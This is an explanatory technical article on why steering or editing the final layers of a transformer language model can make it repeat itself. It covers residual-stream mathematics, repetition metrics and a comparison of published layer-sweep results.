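# Why editing the late layers of a language model can make it repeat itself, and how researchers choose the depth of an intervention

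## How does a transformer produce text, and what does it mean to edit a layer?

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Most current ones are transformers, which process text through a stack of identically designed layers. Researchers can change what a trained transformer writes in two ways without retraining it. In activation steering, they add a vector to the model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer while it runs. They can also rewrite some of its weights, the fixed parameters learned in training, usually to alter a fact. Both methods require choosing a layer. Several groups report that edits in the last layers make a model keep repeating a word or phrase, and many researchers now edit the middle layers instead. For example, Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, found that intervening at the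 final layer produced repetitive loops in two small models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

How an edit could cause a loop depends on what the model does between one word and the next.

### One token's path through the model

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the prompt "The cat sat on the", the model looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each of the five tokens. In both of Srivastav's models, this vector has 2,048 entries.

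The vector for the last token, "the", then goes through the model's L layers. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part (a small feed-forward network), and each part computes a vector and adds it to what is already there:

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the vector at this position after layer l, h(0) is the embedding, and a(l) and m(l) are the outputs of layer l's attention and MLP. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The stream does no processing of its own, and whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer removes it. A vector a researcher adds at layer 5 of 24 is therefore still in the final sum, along with whatever later layers added in response to it.

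Attention is the only part of a layer in which positions interact. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. At every position, each attention head in layer l multiplies h(l−1), the residual stream as it enters the layer, by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and uses the weights to average the values. Information therefore never flows from later positions to earlier ones.

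After layer L comes the final normalisation. In the version that Llama 2 uses, RMSNorm, the model divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned weight. (The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean first.) This step discards the vector's overall length: multiply the whole final stream by ten and the result is practically the same. The unembedding matrix W_U then turns the normalised vector into one score per vocabulary token, the logit:

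logits = Norm(h(L)) · W_U

Ferrando and colleagues leave Norm out of their formula, which makes it easy to see that every layer contributes its own share to each logit. *MMNeuron* (2024) includes Norm. The difference matters for edits because, with Norm, a large added vector contributes its own scores and also shrinks the contribution of everything else in the stream.

The softmax converts logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, so adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7. The program that runs the model then picks either the most probable token (greedy decoding) or a random draw from the distribution. If it picks "mat", it adds "mat" to the end of the text, the model looks up that token's embedding, and the procedure repeats at the next position. The final residual stream affects the next step only through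 the chosen token.

### Two routes from an edit to later text

A transformer usually generates text in two phases, which Kang and Kim (2026) describe in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*. In the first phase, prefill, the model processes the prompt and each layer stores its keys and values in a cache. In the second, decoding, each layer adds the new token's key and value to its cache, and the new token's query attends to everything there. Because of the cache, the model does not have to recompute the whole text for each new token.

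Suppose a researcher adds a vector to the stream after layer l, at one position. Layers l+1 to L then compute altered keys and values at that position, and every later token can attend to them, which is the cache route. The edit may also change which token the program picks at that position. That token then enters the model as input, which is the text route.

An edit after the final layer, L, can't alter any keys or values, because no layers follow it. It can influence later tokens only through the text the model generates. Such an edit does nothing at prompt positions before the last, because only the logits at the last position decide the next token. If researchers apply it only at the last prompt position, it directly affects only the first generated token. If a model loops under an edit after layer L, the cause must be the edit that researchers reapply at each step, the model's ordinary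 response to the text it has already produced, or both.

A single change to the cache can be enough to alter the text that follows. In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) left the residual stream alone and changed the stored keys and values at one prompt position, once before generation began. With greedy decoding, the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, rose from 74.3% to 79.3%. On the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, it fell from 68.5% to 67.2%, so the benefit was not general.

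Belitsky and colleagues also suggest that ordinary steering is fragile because an edit spreads "vertically" through the later layers and "horizontally" into future tokens, and a small change repeated at every step compounds. They present this as an intuition, and it can't fully explain fragility at the last layer, because an edit after layer L has no later layers in which to compound.

### Activation edits

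Most steering uses a single formula:

h′ = h + αv

The steering vector v represents a property, and the steering strength α sets how strongly to apply it. To compute v, researchers commonly run the model on pairs of prompts that differ in the property and average the differences between their activations. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) needed just one pair, such as "Love" and "Hate". They compare the result to a "virtual bias term" because they add the same vector whatever the input.

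The number α means little outside its own study. Srivastav's vector is a direction d of length one that separates, say, English from Chinese activations, multiplied by the average distance between the two languages along d. An α of 1 there moves the stream by one typical language gap, and the experiments go up to 30. In *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026), which covers the generation of text in low-resource languages, the strengths run from 1 to 4 for Llama models and from 25 to 100 for Gemma models. The Llama models often collapsed at the upper end of their range into repetition or empty output, while the Gemma models stayed stable at 100. The relative edit size is a better basis for comparison:

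ρ = ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖

The ratio ρ is the length of the change divided by the length of the stream it changes. Adding a vector of length 10 to a stream of length 100 gives ρ = 0.1, whatever value of α was used to produce that vector.

A projection removes a direction where steering adds one. In Srivastav's version

h′ = h − ((h − μ)·d) d

where μ is the average activation at that layer. If h lies 7 units further along d than the average does, the formula subtracts 7 units of d and leaves the rest of the vector alone. Other versions drop μ and set the component along d to zero instead of to its average. A projection has no strength to tune, and the size of the change differs from token to token: a stream that already sits at the average doesn't move.

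Researchers also choose when to intervene. Srivastav tests edits during prefill only, during decoding only, and throughout. Turner and colleagues add their vector at a few prompt positions, while inference-time intervention (ITI), an earlier method they discuss, adds one at every position. A prompt-only edit at a middle layer still affects later tokens through the cache. A prompt-only edit at the output of the final layer has almost no effect on them, but an edit made there throughout decoding directly affects every token the model produces. So two studies can both report "steering at the last layer" and have run very different experiments.

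### Weight edits

A weight edit changes the model itself and lasts until someone reverses it. Most work on editing facts targets the second matrix of an MLP, W_out, which converts the MLP's neuron activations n into the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream. Replacing W_out with W_out + ΔW makes the MLP add an extra n·ΔW at every position, so the change acts like an activation edit whose vector depends on the context. If ΔW is chosen well, this extra vector is almost zero where the edited fact is irrelevant, but a poorly chosen ΔW changes the residual stream throughout the prompt and the generated text.

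*See the Unseen* (Huang, Lei and colleagues, 2024) summarises how two widely used methods, ROME and MEMIT, compute the weight change ΔW. Both first search for a vector that, when added to the stream at the last token of the subject's name, makes the new answer as probable as possible, for example "basketball" after "Leo Messi plays". They then solve a set of linear equations for a ΔW that reproduces this vector. In ROME, ΔW is a rank-one matrix.

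The final layer computes its keys and values before its MLP runs, so a change to that layer's W_out can influence later tokens only through the text the model generates.

### Which layer is layer 24?

Models differ in depth, so the same layer number can mark different positions in different models. Layer 16 is the final layer of Srivastav's Llama model but two-thirds of the way through the Qwen model, which has 24. Researchers therefore often report relative depth, the layer number divided by L, and *Want Better Synthetic Data?* uses it to place edits at matching points in four models. The late layers are roughly the last fifth of the stack (20 to 24 in a model with 24), though studies draw the line in different places. Comparing models by relative depth assumes that equal fractions of the stack do similar work. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) give this assumption some support in *The Remarkable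 Robustness of LLMs*. They propose a sequence of stages in which the last ones turn features into a next-token prediction and sharpen it, but they warn that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy.

Papers and code number layers differently. Some code counts from 0, so the last of 24 layers is layer 23. Ferrando and colleagues call the embedding state 0, which makes state 24 the output of the last layer. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) calls the embedding state 1 and assigns each state to the start of its layer, so state 24 is the *input* of the last layer and the final output is state 25. Turner and colleagues also add their vector to a layer's input. An error of one layer may hardly matter elsewhere in the stack, but at the last layer it determines whether the edit can affect later tokens through the cache, because a vector changes that layer's keys and values only if it is added before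 the layer.

The denominator used to calculate relative depth can also vary. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) divides the layer index by the number of hidden states the model returns, which is 25 for a 24-layer model if the embedding is included. "After the last layer" can also mean either before or after the final normalisation. The normalisation rescales a vector added before it along with everything else, but a vector added afterwards reaches the unembedding at full length.

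### Measuring repetition

Repetition collapse is generation that falls into repeating a token, phrase or sentence and doesn't leave it. To detect it automatically, researchers count n-grams, runs of n consecutive tokens. The repeated n-gram rate is the share of n-grams that duplicate an earlier one, or 1 minus the number of distinct n-grams over the total. The n-gram entropy measures how evenly the text spreads over its n-grams:

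H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is each distinct n-gram's share of the total.

Here are three texts of twelve words each, with words standing in for tokens. The looping one is "the cat sat the cat sat the cat sat the cat sat". It contains eleven bigrams (n = 2) but only three distinct ones, with counts of 4, 4 and 3. Its repeated rate is 1 − 3/11 = 0.73, and its entropy is 1.57 bits. The normal one is "the cat sat by the door and watched the rain until dark". All eleven of its bigrams differ, so its repeated rate is 0 and its entropy is log₂ 11 = 3.46 bits, the maximum for eleven bigrams. The nonsense one is "lamp seven under purple although Tuesday rinse of bracket sing quickly them".

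| Text | Repeated bigram rate | Bigram entropy (bits) | Single-word entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looping | 0.73 | 1.57 | 1.58 |
| Normal | 0 | 3.46 | 3.19 |
| Nonsense | 0 | 3.46 | 3.58 |

The nonsense scores the same as the normal sentence on bigrams and better on single words, because the normal sentence uses "the" three times. Both measures detect loops, but neither measures whether a text makes sense.

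Huang and colleagues explain that the "fluency" score reported in papers on knowledge editing is a weighted sum of n-gram entropies and "definitely not the Fluency in our common sense". They compare two continuations about the actress Danielle Darrieux. One strays into awards and film titles and scores 634.89. The other repeats the word "English" but stays closer to the subject, and scores 622.64. Neither gets stuck in a loop, so a gap of twelve points doesn't establish that a model has broken down. For that reason, they also measure how closely the output resembles Wikipedia text about the edited answer, a score that should fall if the model only repeated its target.

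Varied nonsense occurs in real experiments as well as in constructed examples. When Lad and colleagues deleted a model's first layer or swapped it with the second, the model's predictions spread over a great many tokens. An entropy score computed on text sampled from such a model would look healthy.

Ordinary text repeats some n-grams, so a raw repetition score is hard to interpret alone. Even the steered outputs that Srivastav presents as high quality have repetition rates between 0.036 and 0.126, and longer texts accumulate more repeats. Sampling settings can also hide a loop. Turner and colleagues used a frequency penalty of 1.0, which by the usual definition lowers a token's logit by 1 each time it appears, cutting its odds to about 37% of what they were. Their samples are therefore weak evidence of how readily the same edit would cause a loop without the penalty.

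## What has been observed when the late layers are steered?

The fullest evidence comes from Srivastav, who generated more than 1.26 million texts from Qwen 3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct while steering one layer at a time towards another language. For each setting, Srivastav measured which language the model produced and how much the text repeated itself. Many other steering papers compare layers, but few test the last layer, and most measure something other than repetition.

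### How Srivastav built the language direction

Srivastav computed a separate direction for each layer. Srivastav ran the models on 20,000 pairs of translated sentences from United Nations documents, recorded the residual stream at every layer and subtracted that layer's average. Principal component analysis (PCA) then gave the 150 directions along which the activations varied most.

Much of that variation presumably has nothing to do with language. To find the direction that does, Srivastav computed Cohen's d for each direction. This is the distance between the two languages' averages along the direction, divided by the typical spread within a language. For example, if English sentences average −6 along some direction and Chinese sentences average +6, with a standard deviation of 3 in each language, Cohen's d is 12/3 = 4, and the two groups hardly overlap. Srivastav used the direction with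 the largest value as the language direction for that layer.

Srivastav's α sets the size of the edit as a multiple of the language gap, which is the distance between the average English state and the average Chinese state. In this example the gap is 12. An α of 0.5 moves an average English state halfway to the Chinese average, an α of 3 moves it two gaps past that average, and an α of 30 moves it by 360.

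Srivastav took the test prompts from FLORES-200, a translation benchmark, using 500 English-Chinese sentence pairs and 100 English-Spanish pairs. Srivastav also varied the prompt format, for example by adding a system prompt in the target language. The main score for Chinese was the share of generated characters in Chinese script. For Spanish, which shares its alphabet with English, Srivastav used the probability that a language classifier assigned to Spanish.

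### Layers 17 to 23 steer well and layer 24 loops

Without steering, Qwen answers English prompts in English, with a Chinese ratio of 0.000. Edits in the early layers have little effect, especially at layer 12, where the paper's sample reply for α = 3 is still in English. Steering works from layer 17 on. With α = 3 at that layer, the Chinese ratio is 0.949, the repetition rate is 0.043, and the model writes ordinary Chinese. Srivastav gives layers 17 to 23 as the range in which the edit switches the language and leaves the text fluent.

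That range runs from 71% to 96% of the model's depth. Layers 20 to 23 are in the last fifth of the model, and steering them works well. So in Qwen the trouble starts abruptly at the final layer rather than building up gradually through the late ones.

Layer 24 of Qwen has the best Chinese ratio in the model, close to 1 at every strength above zero. But the ratio doesn't account for repetition, so a reply that repeats one Chinese character fifty times also has a ratio of 1. Srivastav therefore plots repetition maps, which are grids that use colour to show the repetition rate for each combination of layer and strength. On these maps, output collapses into repetition when the final layer of each model is steered (layer 24 in Qwen and layer 16 in Llama).

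Srivastav writes that the final layers "consistently collapse into repetitive degeneration", but the paper's table of high-quality Qwen settings contradicts this. One of its two English-to-Chinese entries is layer 24, the final layer, at α = 0.5 (half a language gap), with a Chinese ratio of 0.981 and a repetition rate of 0.036. Both figures are better than those for layer 17, which was steered by three language gaps. The sample reply for layer 24 is a fluent Chinese sentence about the diabetes specialist in the prompt. The final layer therefore fails over a range of strengths that begins above half a language gap.

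The English sample replies in the paper mostly break off mid-sentence after about thirty words, so the outputs behind the 0.036 figure seem to have been short. A loop that took two hundred words to develop would not appear in them. The figure shows that a weak edit at layer 24 doesn't cause a loop immediately, but not whether it would cause one in a long answer.

Srivastav also used projection to remove the language direction instead of adding to it, and the final layer again behaved differently from the rest. When Qwen received Chinese prompts, removing the direction in the early and middle layers left the Chinese ratio at its usual 0.890, but removing it at layer 24 cut the ratio to 0.176. In Llama, removing it at layer 16 cut the ratio from 0.934 to 0.26. Srivastav interprets this as a return to English, the models' default language. That may well be right, but a loop of English words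 would also lower the Chinese ratio, and Srivastav gives no repetition rate with these numbers.

Srivastav extends the finding to all tested settings, although both repetition maps show only English-to-Chinese steering. For English to Spanish, Srivastav lists Llama's last three layers, 14 to 16, among those where steering succeeds. A language classifier would probably recognise an endlessly repeated Spanish phrase as Spanish, so this success doesn't establish whether the output was looping.

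### What the random vectors test

A push of a given size might disturb a model whatever its direction. To check this, Srivastav repeated the edits with random vectors of the same length. In 2,048 dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any chosen direction, with a cosine of typically about 1/√2048, or 0.02. The part of a random push that lies along the language direction is therefore only about 2% as large as the language push.

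At layer 18 of Qwen with α = 5, steering from English to Chinese with the language vector raised the Chinese ratio to 0.994, while random vectors raised it only to 0.027. Steering from Chinese to English with the language vector lowered the ratio from 0.890 to 0.001, while random vectors lowered it only to 0.866. The switch therefore depends on the vector's direction, since random vectors of the same size barely changed the language.

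The result is less clear for Llama, because random vectors also cause some drift between languages in its late layers. Srivastav attributes this to the model's smaller size. But with only one model from each family, the effect of size can't be separated from those of training data and architecture, which also differ between the two models.

These controls were designed to test language, and Srivastav reports only language ratios for them, so they don't show whether a loop needs a particular direction. If a random vector at layer 24 made Qwen repeat one English word forever, the Chinese ratio would be zero and the vector would look harmless. A repetition map for random vectors would settle the question without new generations, since Srivastav already has the texts.

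Srivastav's measurements of relative edit size also raise doubt about whether depth alone explains the loops. In layers 17 to 23 at moderate strengths, the edit is about 0.1 to 0.4 times as long as the stream. Srivastav adds that complete collapse occurs only when the edit is much larger than the original state. If so, editing the final layer may cause loops partly because edits there are large.

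In *Centered Ablation*, Dang and Ngo (2026) made a directional edit at the last layer of eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Only Gemma-2-9B collapsed into repetition, on half of its prompts.

### The memorisation study and its "layer 31"

One earlier result seems to contradict Srivastav's. In *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering*, Suri, Anand and Bhaskar (2025) steered a model to stop it from reciting the opening lines of well-known novels, and tested how much the steering damaged the model. They found that steering did more damage at early layers than at layer 31.

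Suri and colleagues took their vectors from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a feature, and many features match a recognisable topic, such as cats or San Francisco. For each of 100 runs, the researchers randomly chose a layer from 9, 20 and 31, one of the 131,072 features at that layer, and a strength between −100 and 100. They then asked the model to paraphrase 50 sentences from news articles, among other tasks.

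| Layer steered | BERTScore | METEOR | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.42 | 33.61 | 1 |
| 9 | 42.18 | 13.94 | 2.166 |
| 20 | 46.04 | 17.63 | 1.798 |
| 31 | 50.29 | 21.93 | 1.791 |

BERTScore and METEOR measure how closely a paraphrase matches one written by a person, so higher is better. The perplexity ratio measures how much less predictable the steered text is than the unsteered text for GPT-2, an older model, so lower is better. On the first two measures, steering does steadily less damage at deeper layers. The perplexity ratio is nearly the same for layers 20 and 31 but differs for layer 9.

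The model is Gemma-2-9B-IT. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), which steers the same model, numbers its layers up to 41. Counting from 0, that makes 42 layers, so layer 31 is the 32nd, at a relative depth of 76%, and ten more layers follow it. Layer 31 is easy to mistake for the last layer because it is the last in the widely used 8-billion-parameter Llama models, which have 32 layers, also counted from 0.

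The conflict with Srivastav mostly disappears when depth is expressed as a fraction. A depth of 76% in Qwen 3.5-2B is layer 18, well inside the range where steered output stayed fluent. Suri and colleagues tested no layer in the last fifth of Gemma, so their results don't cover that range.

Layer 31 is robust only in relative terms, since steering it still lowered BERTScore by 9 points and METEOR by a third. Reasoning tests give better evidence of this robustness. On questions about dates, logical order and sarcasm, steering layer 31 left performance near normal across the range of strengths, while steering layers 9 and 20 hurt it at strengths beyond 50 in either direction. With about 33 runs per layer, each using a different feature and strength, small differences between layers mean little.

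None of these scores measures repetition, and perplexity can hide it. GPT-2 assigns very high probability to the tenth copy of a phrase, so a looping text can score better than a normal one. The printed samples are more informative. With a feature for distressing experiences at layer 20 and a strength of 84, the model wrote "things things terrible things, things horrible, weather weather, burning pain pain". The text keeps returning to a few words without settling into a fixed cycle. This edit was in the middle of the network, so a rule against late edits would not have prevented it.

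### Late steering in models over 7 billion parameters

The closest counterpart to Srivastav's work on a larger model is *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that also steers output language. It covers 32 languages and mainly uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. Its best steering method takes the difference between two languages' average activations, scales it to length one and multiplies it by α. Another model, Qwen-3-8B, rates each reply from 0 to 2 for relevance and coherence. The rating instructions list both repetitive text and gibberish as failures, so a loop should lower the score.

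Here, strong edits in the early layers severely damaged the text, while edits in the late layers left it coherent even at high strengths. An α of 1 was enough in the early layers. Later layers needed a higher α, and α = 5 worked best around layer 20, 63% of the way through the model. With that setting, 83.5% of replies were in the target language and the average relevance score was 85.5%.

This does not directly contradict Srivastav, for two reasons. First, the strengths have different units. An α of 5 in *CLaS-Bench* means a vector of length 5 at any layer, rather than five language gaps. Second, all of Qwen's late layers except the last were also fine in Srivastav's experiments, and a general statement about late layers can easily omit a single bad one.

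Steering an early layer can also work well. In Aya-Expanse-8B, the second model in the benchmark, the same method worked best at layer 4 with α = 10, and relevance averaged 92.1%. The two models are about the same size and were steered in the same way for the same purpose, but the best depth was very different in each.

Late edits sometimes look safe because they have little effect. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct along a direction that separates agreement with the user from disagreement. The effect was largest at layer 8 and negligible at layer 24, three-quarters of the way through the model. *From Geometry to Behavior* steered Gemma-2-9B-IT towards using analogies and counted keywords in the output that signal them. At a strength of 0.6, it found three keywords with the edit at layer 29 and one or two with the edit at layers 32 to 41. These counts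 are too small to rank the layers reliably, but they suggest that edits have less effect near the end of the model.

To test a late layer fairly, researchers would raise the strength until the intended change appears and only then judge the quality of the text. Srivastav's grid of layers and strengths allows this comparison. A sweep at one fixed strength does not, because a layer can look robust only because the edit was weak.

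*Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model, steering generally works better in later layers, and large coefficients do the most harm in early layers. But one of the main tests was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. A model that only has to name an option has hardly any room to fall into a loop, so good scores on MMLU are weak evidence that it would avoid loops in longer text.

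### Evidence for stopping before the end

The clearest support for leaving out the late layers in a model over 7 billion parameters comes from *ReflCtrl* (2025), which edits many layers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B at once to control how much the model reflects on its own work. At a fixed strength, accuracy was highest when the edit skipped the first six and the last six layers. The model has 32 layers, so the last six are 19% of them, or about a fifth. However, repetition is only one of many reasons accuracy can fall.

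Other sweeps favour the middle of the network but stop too early to test the end. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B, by far the largest model in this group, produced better output when steered at layer 33 (41% depth) than at layer 50 (62.5%). Layer 50 is still before the last third of the model. The researchers suggest that an earlier edit leaves more layers in which the model can correct the disturbance, but they acknowledge that they chose the layer after seeing the results, which could bias the comparison.

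*DimSteer* (2026), which finds directions for writing style, tested six layers of Qwen3.5-4B between 12 and 25. A Llama model judged 72 comparisons, covering four prompts and three style directions at each layer. Layers 18 to 24 gave the most consistent balance between visible style change and fluent text. Earlier and later layers tended to produce either a weaker effect or unstable output. However, layer 25 was the only later layer tested, and the researchers call the sweep a calibration for this one model.

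### The observations side by side

The table lists the results by relative depth. Where a study counts layers from 0, the depths are approximate.

| Study | Model | Relative depth | Edit | Strength | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastav | Qwen 3.5-2B | 71–96% | Language vector | α of 2–3 in the samples | Fluent text in the new language |
| Srivastav | Qwen 3.5-2B | 100% | Language vector | α = 0.5 | Fluent Chinese, repetition 0.036 |
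| Srivastav | Qwen 3.5-2B | 100% | Language vector | Higher α, range up to 30 | Loops |
| Srivastav | Llama-3.2-1B | 100% | Language vector | Range up to 30 | Loops |
| Dang and Ngo | Eight models, 0.5B–9B | 100% | Directional edit | Fixed | Loops in Gemma-2-9B only, on half its prompts |
| Suri and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B-IT | About 25%, 50% and 75% | Random features | −100 to 100 | Less damage with depth; one very repetitive sample at 50% |
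| *From Geometry to Behavior* | Gemma-2-9B-IT | About 80–100% | Analogy vector | 0.6 | Weaker effect than at 70% |
| *CLaS-Bench* | Llama-3.1-8B | Late layers | Language vector of length α | High α | Text stays coherent |
| *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* | Llama-3-8B | 75% | Disagreement vector | Not comparable | Almost no effect |
| *ReflCtrl* | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Last 19% skipped | Reflection vector, many layers | −0.48 | Highest accuracy, with the first 19% also skipped |
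| *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* | Llama-3.3-70B | 41% and 62.5% | Feature steering | Not comparable | Better output at 41% |

The evidence for any general claim about the final layer is limited. In this group, only Srivastav, and separately Dang and Ngo, edited the last layer's output and reported how often the text collapsed. They tested ten models in total, none larger than 9 billion parameters, and three looped. The count also combines different kinds of edits, and Srivastav tried far higher strengths than Dang and Ngo.

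Researchers have steered the last layers of larger models, but in tests that could not reveal a loop because they scored only the most probable next token. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tried every layer of up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, using vectors that represent a simple task, such as naming a country's capital. Even for one-word answers, the best layer varied widely between models and between tasks, and some models didn't respond at any layer. With the original settings, one of the two kinds of vector reached at least 90% of the accuracy that five worked examples give, but only in 20% of model-task combinations. A search over layers, strengths and attention heads raised that share to 52%. Because results vary this much, it is risky to assume that a safe range of layers in Qwen 3.5-2B, or a trap at its end, will sit at the same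 relative depth in another model.

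## Why would a constant push at the final layer produce the same tokens again and again?

After the final layer, only the normalisation and the unembedding remain, and neither brings in information from earlier positions. A vector added there therefore favours the same tokens at every step, whatever the text is about. If the push is strong enough, the model produces the same token every time, which may explain Srivastav's loops.

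### From a steering vector to a logit bias

Let z be the logits that the model would have produced without the edit. Let c be the logits that it would produce if the final residual stream consisted of the steering vector v and nothing else:

z = Norm(h) · W_U

c = Norm(v) · W_U

With RMSNorm, the logits after the edit are a mixture of the two:

z′ = (z + ρc) / k, where k = ‖h + αv‖ / ‖h‖

Here ρ is the relative edit size, and k is the factor by which the edit lengthens the stream. The factor k appears because RMSNorm divides by the length of the stream after the vector is added. If v is perpendicular to h, then k = √(1 + ρ²).

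The scores in c depend only on v and the model's weights, so they are the same at every step. The token with the highest score in c gets the largest boost whether the model is writing a recipe or a proof. The size of the boost varies a little because the residual stream vector is longer at some positions than at others, but the favoured tokens keep the same order.

The next table shows how much weight each part gets when v is perpendicular to h.

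| Relative edit size ρ | Weight on the model's own logits (1/k) | Weight on the vector's logits (ρ/k) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.995 |

Normalisation limits the push, since the weight on c never exceeds 1 in this case, but it also shrinks everything the model had computed from the context. Beyond a ρ of about 3, a stronger edit hardly increases the push and mainly removes what is left of the context. Suppose one word's logit is 5 higher than another's, which is odds of 148 to 1. At ρ = 3 the lead shrinks to 1.6 logits, or odds of about 5 to 1, before counting the push's direct effect on either word.

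If a researcher adds the vector after the normalisation instead, the logits become z′ = z + αv·W_U. The model's original logits z keep their full size, and the push grows without limit as α increases.

### What happens at very large strengths

As α grows, z′ approaches c, and the context stops affecting the output. Greedy decoding then picks the same token, the top one in c, at every step.

Sampling gives a different result, because the model draws each token from the same fixed distribution, the softmax of c. If that distribution puts 97% on one token, the text is almost entirely that token repeated. If it gives five tokens 20% each, the text is a random sequence of those five tokens, which would score badly on the repetition measures but have no fixed cycle.

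This limit can't produce a repeated phrase under greedy decoding. To write "the cat sat the cat sat", a model has to choose "cat" after "the" and "sat" after "cat", so its choice must still depend on the text. A phrase loop at the final layer would therefore also require the model's tendency to copy what it has already written.

### How large does the bias have to be?

A loop can begin well before the limit. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.01 and an edit raises its logit by b while leaving the other logits alone. Its odds increase by a factor of e^b, so its new probability is

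p′ = p·e^b / (1 − p + p·e^b)

The table gives the result for three values of b. The last two columns assume that the token's probability without the edit stays at 0.01.

| Increase in logit | New probability | Chance of ten in a row | Average length of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.07 | about 3 in a trillion | 1.1 |
| +5 | 0.60 | 0.006 | 2.5 |
| +8 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 31 |

When the push adds 5 to a token's logit, that token makes up more than half of the text, but long runs of it are rare. At +8, a run of ten is likely. A moderate increase in steering strength can therefore take the model from overusing a token to repeating it many times in a row.

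Greedy decoding makes the change even more abrupt because it always picks the most probable token. If that token has a probability of 0.5 and ours has 0.01, it leads ours by ln(0.5/0.01) = 3.9 logits. Raising the boost from 3.8 to 4 therefore switches the output at that step to our token.

A moderate edit can produce boosts of this size. If a vector's top token scores 20 in c, an edit with ρ = 0.4 adds 0.37 × 20 = 7.4 to that token's logit and shrinks the model's own logits by only 7%. Vectors that spread their scores more evenly over the vocabulary must be longer to have the same effect.

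### Why a weak push can still give fluent text

At Qwen's final layer, Srivastav's weakest reported edit gave fluent Chinese, and only stronger edits made the model repeat itself. A constant bias can produce both results, because a language vector raises the scores of thousands of Chinese tokens at once, some slightly more than others.

The example in the table uses an English word E and two Chinese words, A and B. The vector gives them scores of 0, 4 and 5 in c. A fits the context better than B at the first step, but B fits better at the second. The table lists z + ρc for each word and omits the division by k, which doesn't change which word has the highest score.

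| ρ | First step (E, A, B) | Second step (E, A, B) | Greedy output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, 8, 5 | 10, 5, 8 | English |
| 1 | 10, 12, 10 | 10, 9, 13 | A B |
| 4 | 10, 24, 25 | 10, 21, 28 | B B |

At ρ = 1, the push is big enough to rule out English, but the model's choice among the Chinese words still depends on the context. Above ρ = 3, the vector's slightly larger boost to B outweighs the effect of the context, so the model writes B every time. Steering therefore works over a range of strengths, and above that range the model loops.

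This fits what Srivastav observed, but it doesn't prove that the loops arose this way. A direct test would be to multiply the steering vector by the unembedding matrix and check whether the top token is the one the model repeats. If the explanation is right, a random vector should also cause a loop when it is long enough, because every vector has some top token.

This explanation applies only to edits that add the same vector at every token. The loops Dang and Ngo reported in Gemma-2-9B came from a directional edit, which isn't a constant push because it changes the residual stream by a different amount at each token.

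### A constant push that improves a model

A constant push at the last layer can also be useful. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained steering vectors to improve a model's mathematics. They froze the model's weights and added a vector, initially all zeros, to the output of one layer. They then trained the vector by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to maths problems. They repeated this for each of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the 32 layers of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct.

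The table gives the average accuracy on six maths benchmarks, in per cent, with the models sampling their answers.

| Setting | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Vector at the last layer | 29.4 | 14.7 |
| Vector at the second-to-last layer | 36.9 | 20.1 |
| Vector at the best single layer | 40.1 | 24.7 |
| Training all the weights | 43.8 | 26.4 |

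In Qwen, one vector at the last layer closed half of the gap to full training. To find out how, Sinii and colleagues multiplied the vector by the unembedding matrix, without the normalisation. The best match was the token "To", with a cosine similarity of 0.37. They then ran the model on 1,000 problems and recorded how the vector changed each token's probability at each position. "To" again had the largest increases, mostly as the first token of the answer.

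If the vector works by making the model begin with "To", then writing "To" at the end of the prompt should work equally well. The unsteered model gained 10 to 11 percentage points this way, about 75% of the gain from the vector. Presumably an answer that opens with "To" tends to continue with a plan for solving the problem.

Although the same vector acted at every later step, the model didn't write "To To To". As Sinii and colleagues point out, the effect of a fixed bias depends on the logits it is added to. Suppose the bias is +5 and "To" has a 5% chance of starting an answer. The bias raises that to 89%. Immediately after "To", a second "To" might have a chance of one in a million, and the same bias raises it only to about 0.015%. The worked example above held the base probability at 0.01, but in ordinary text it falls sharply once the token has appeared, which strongly protects against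 this kind of loop.

Training also limits the size of the vector, because a vector that made the model loop would rarely lead to a correct answer and so would receive little reward. Srivastav's strengths came from a preset range, so training didn't limit them in this way.

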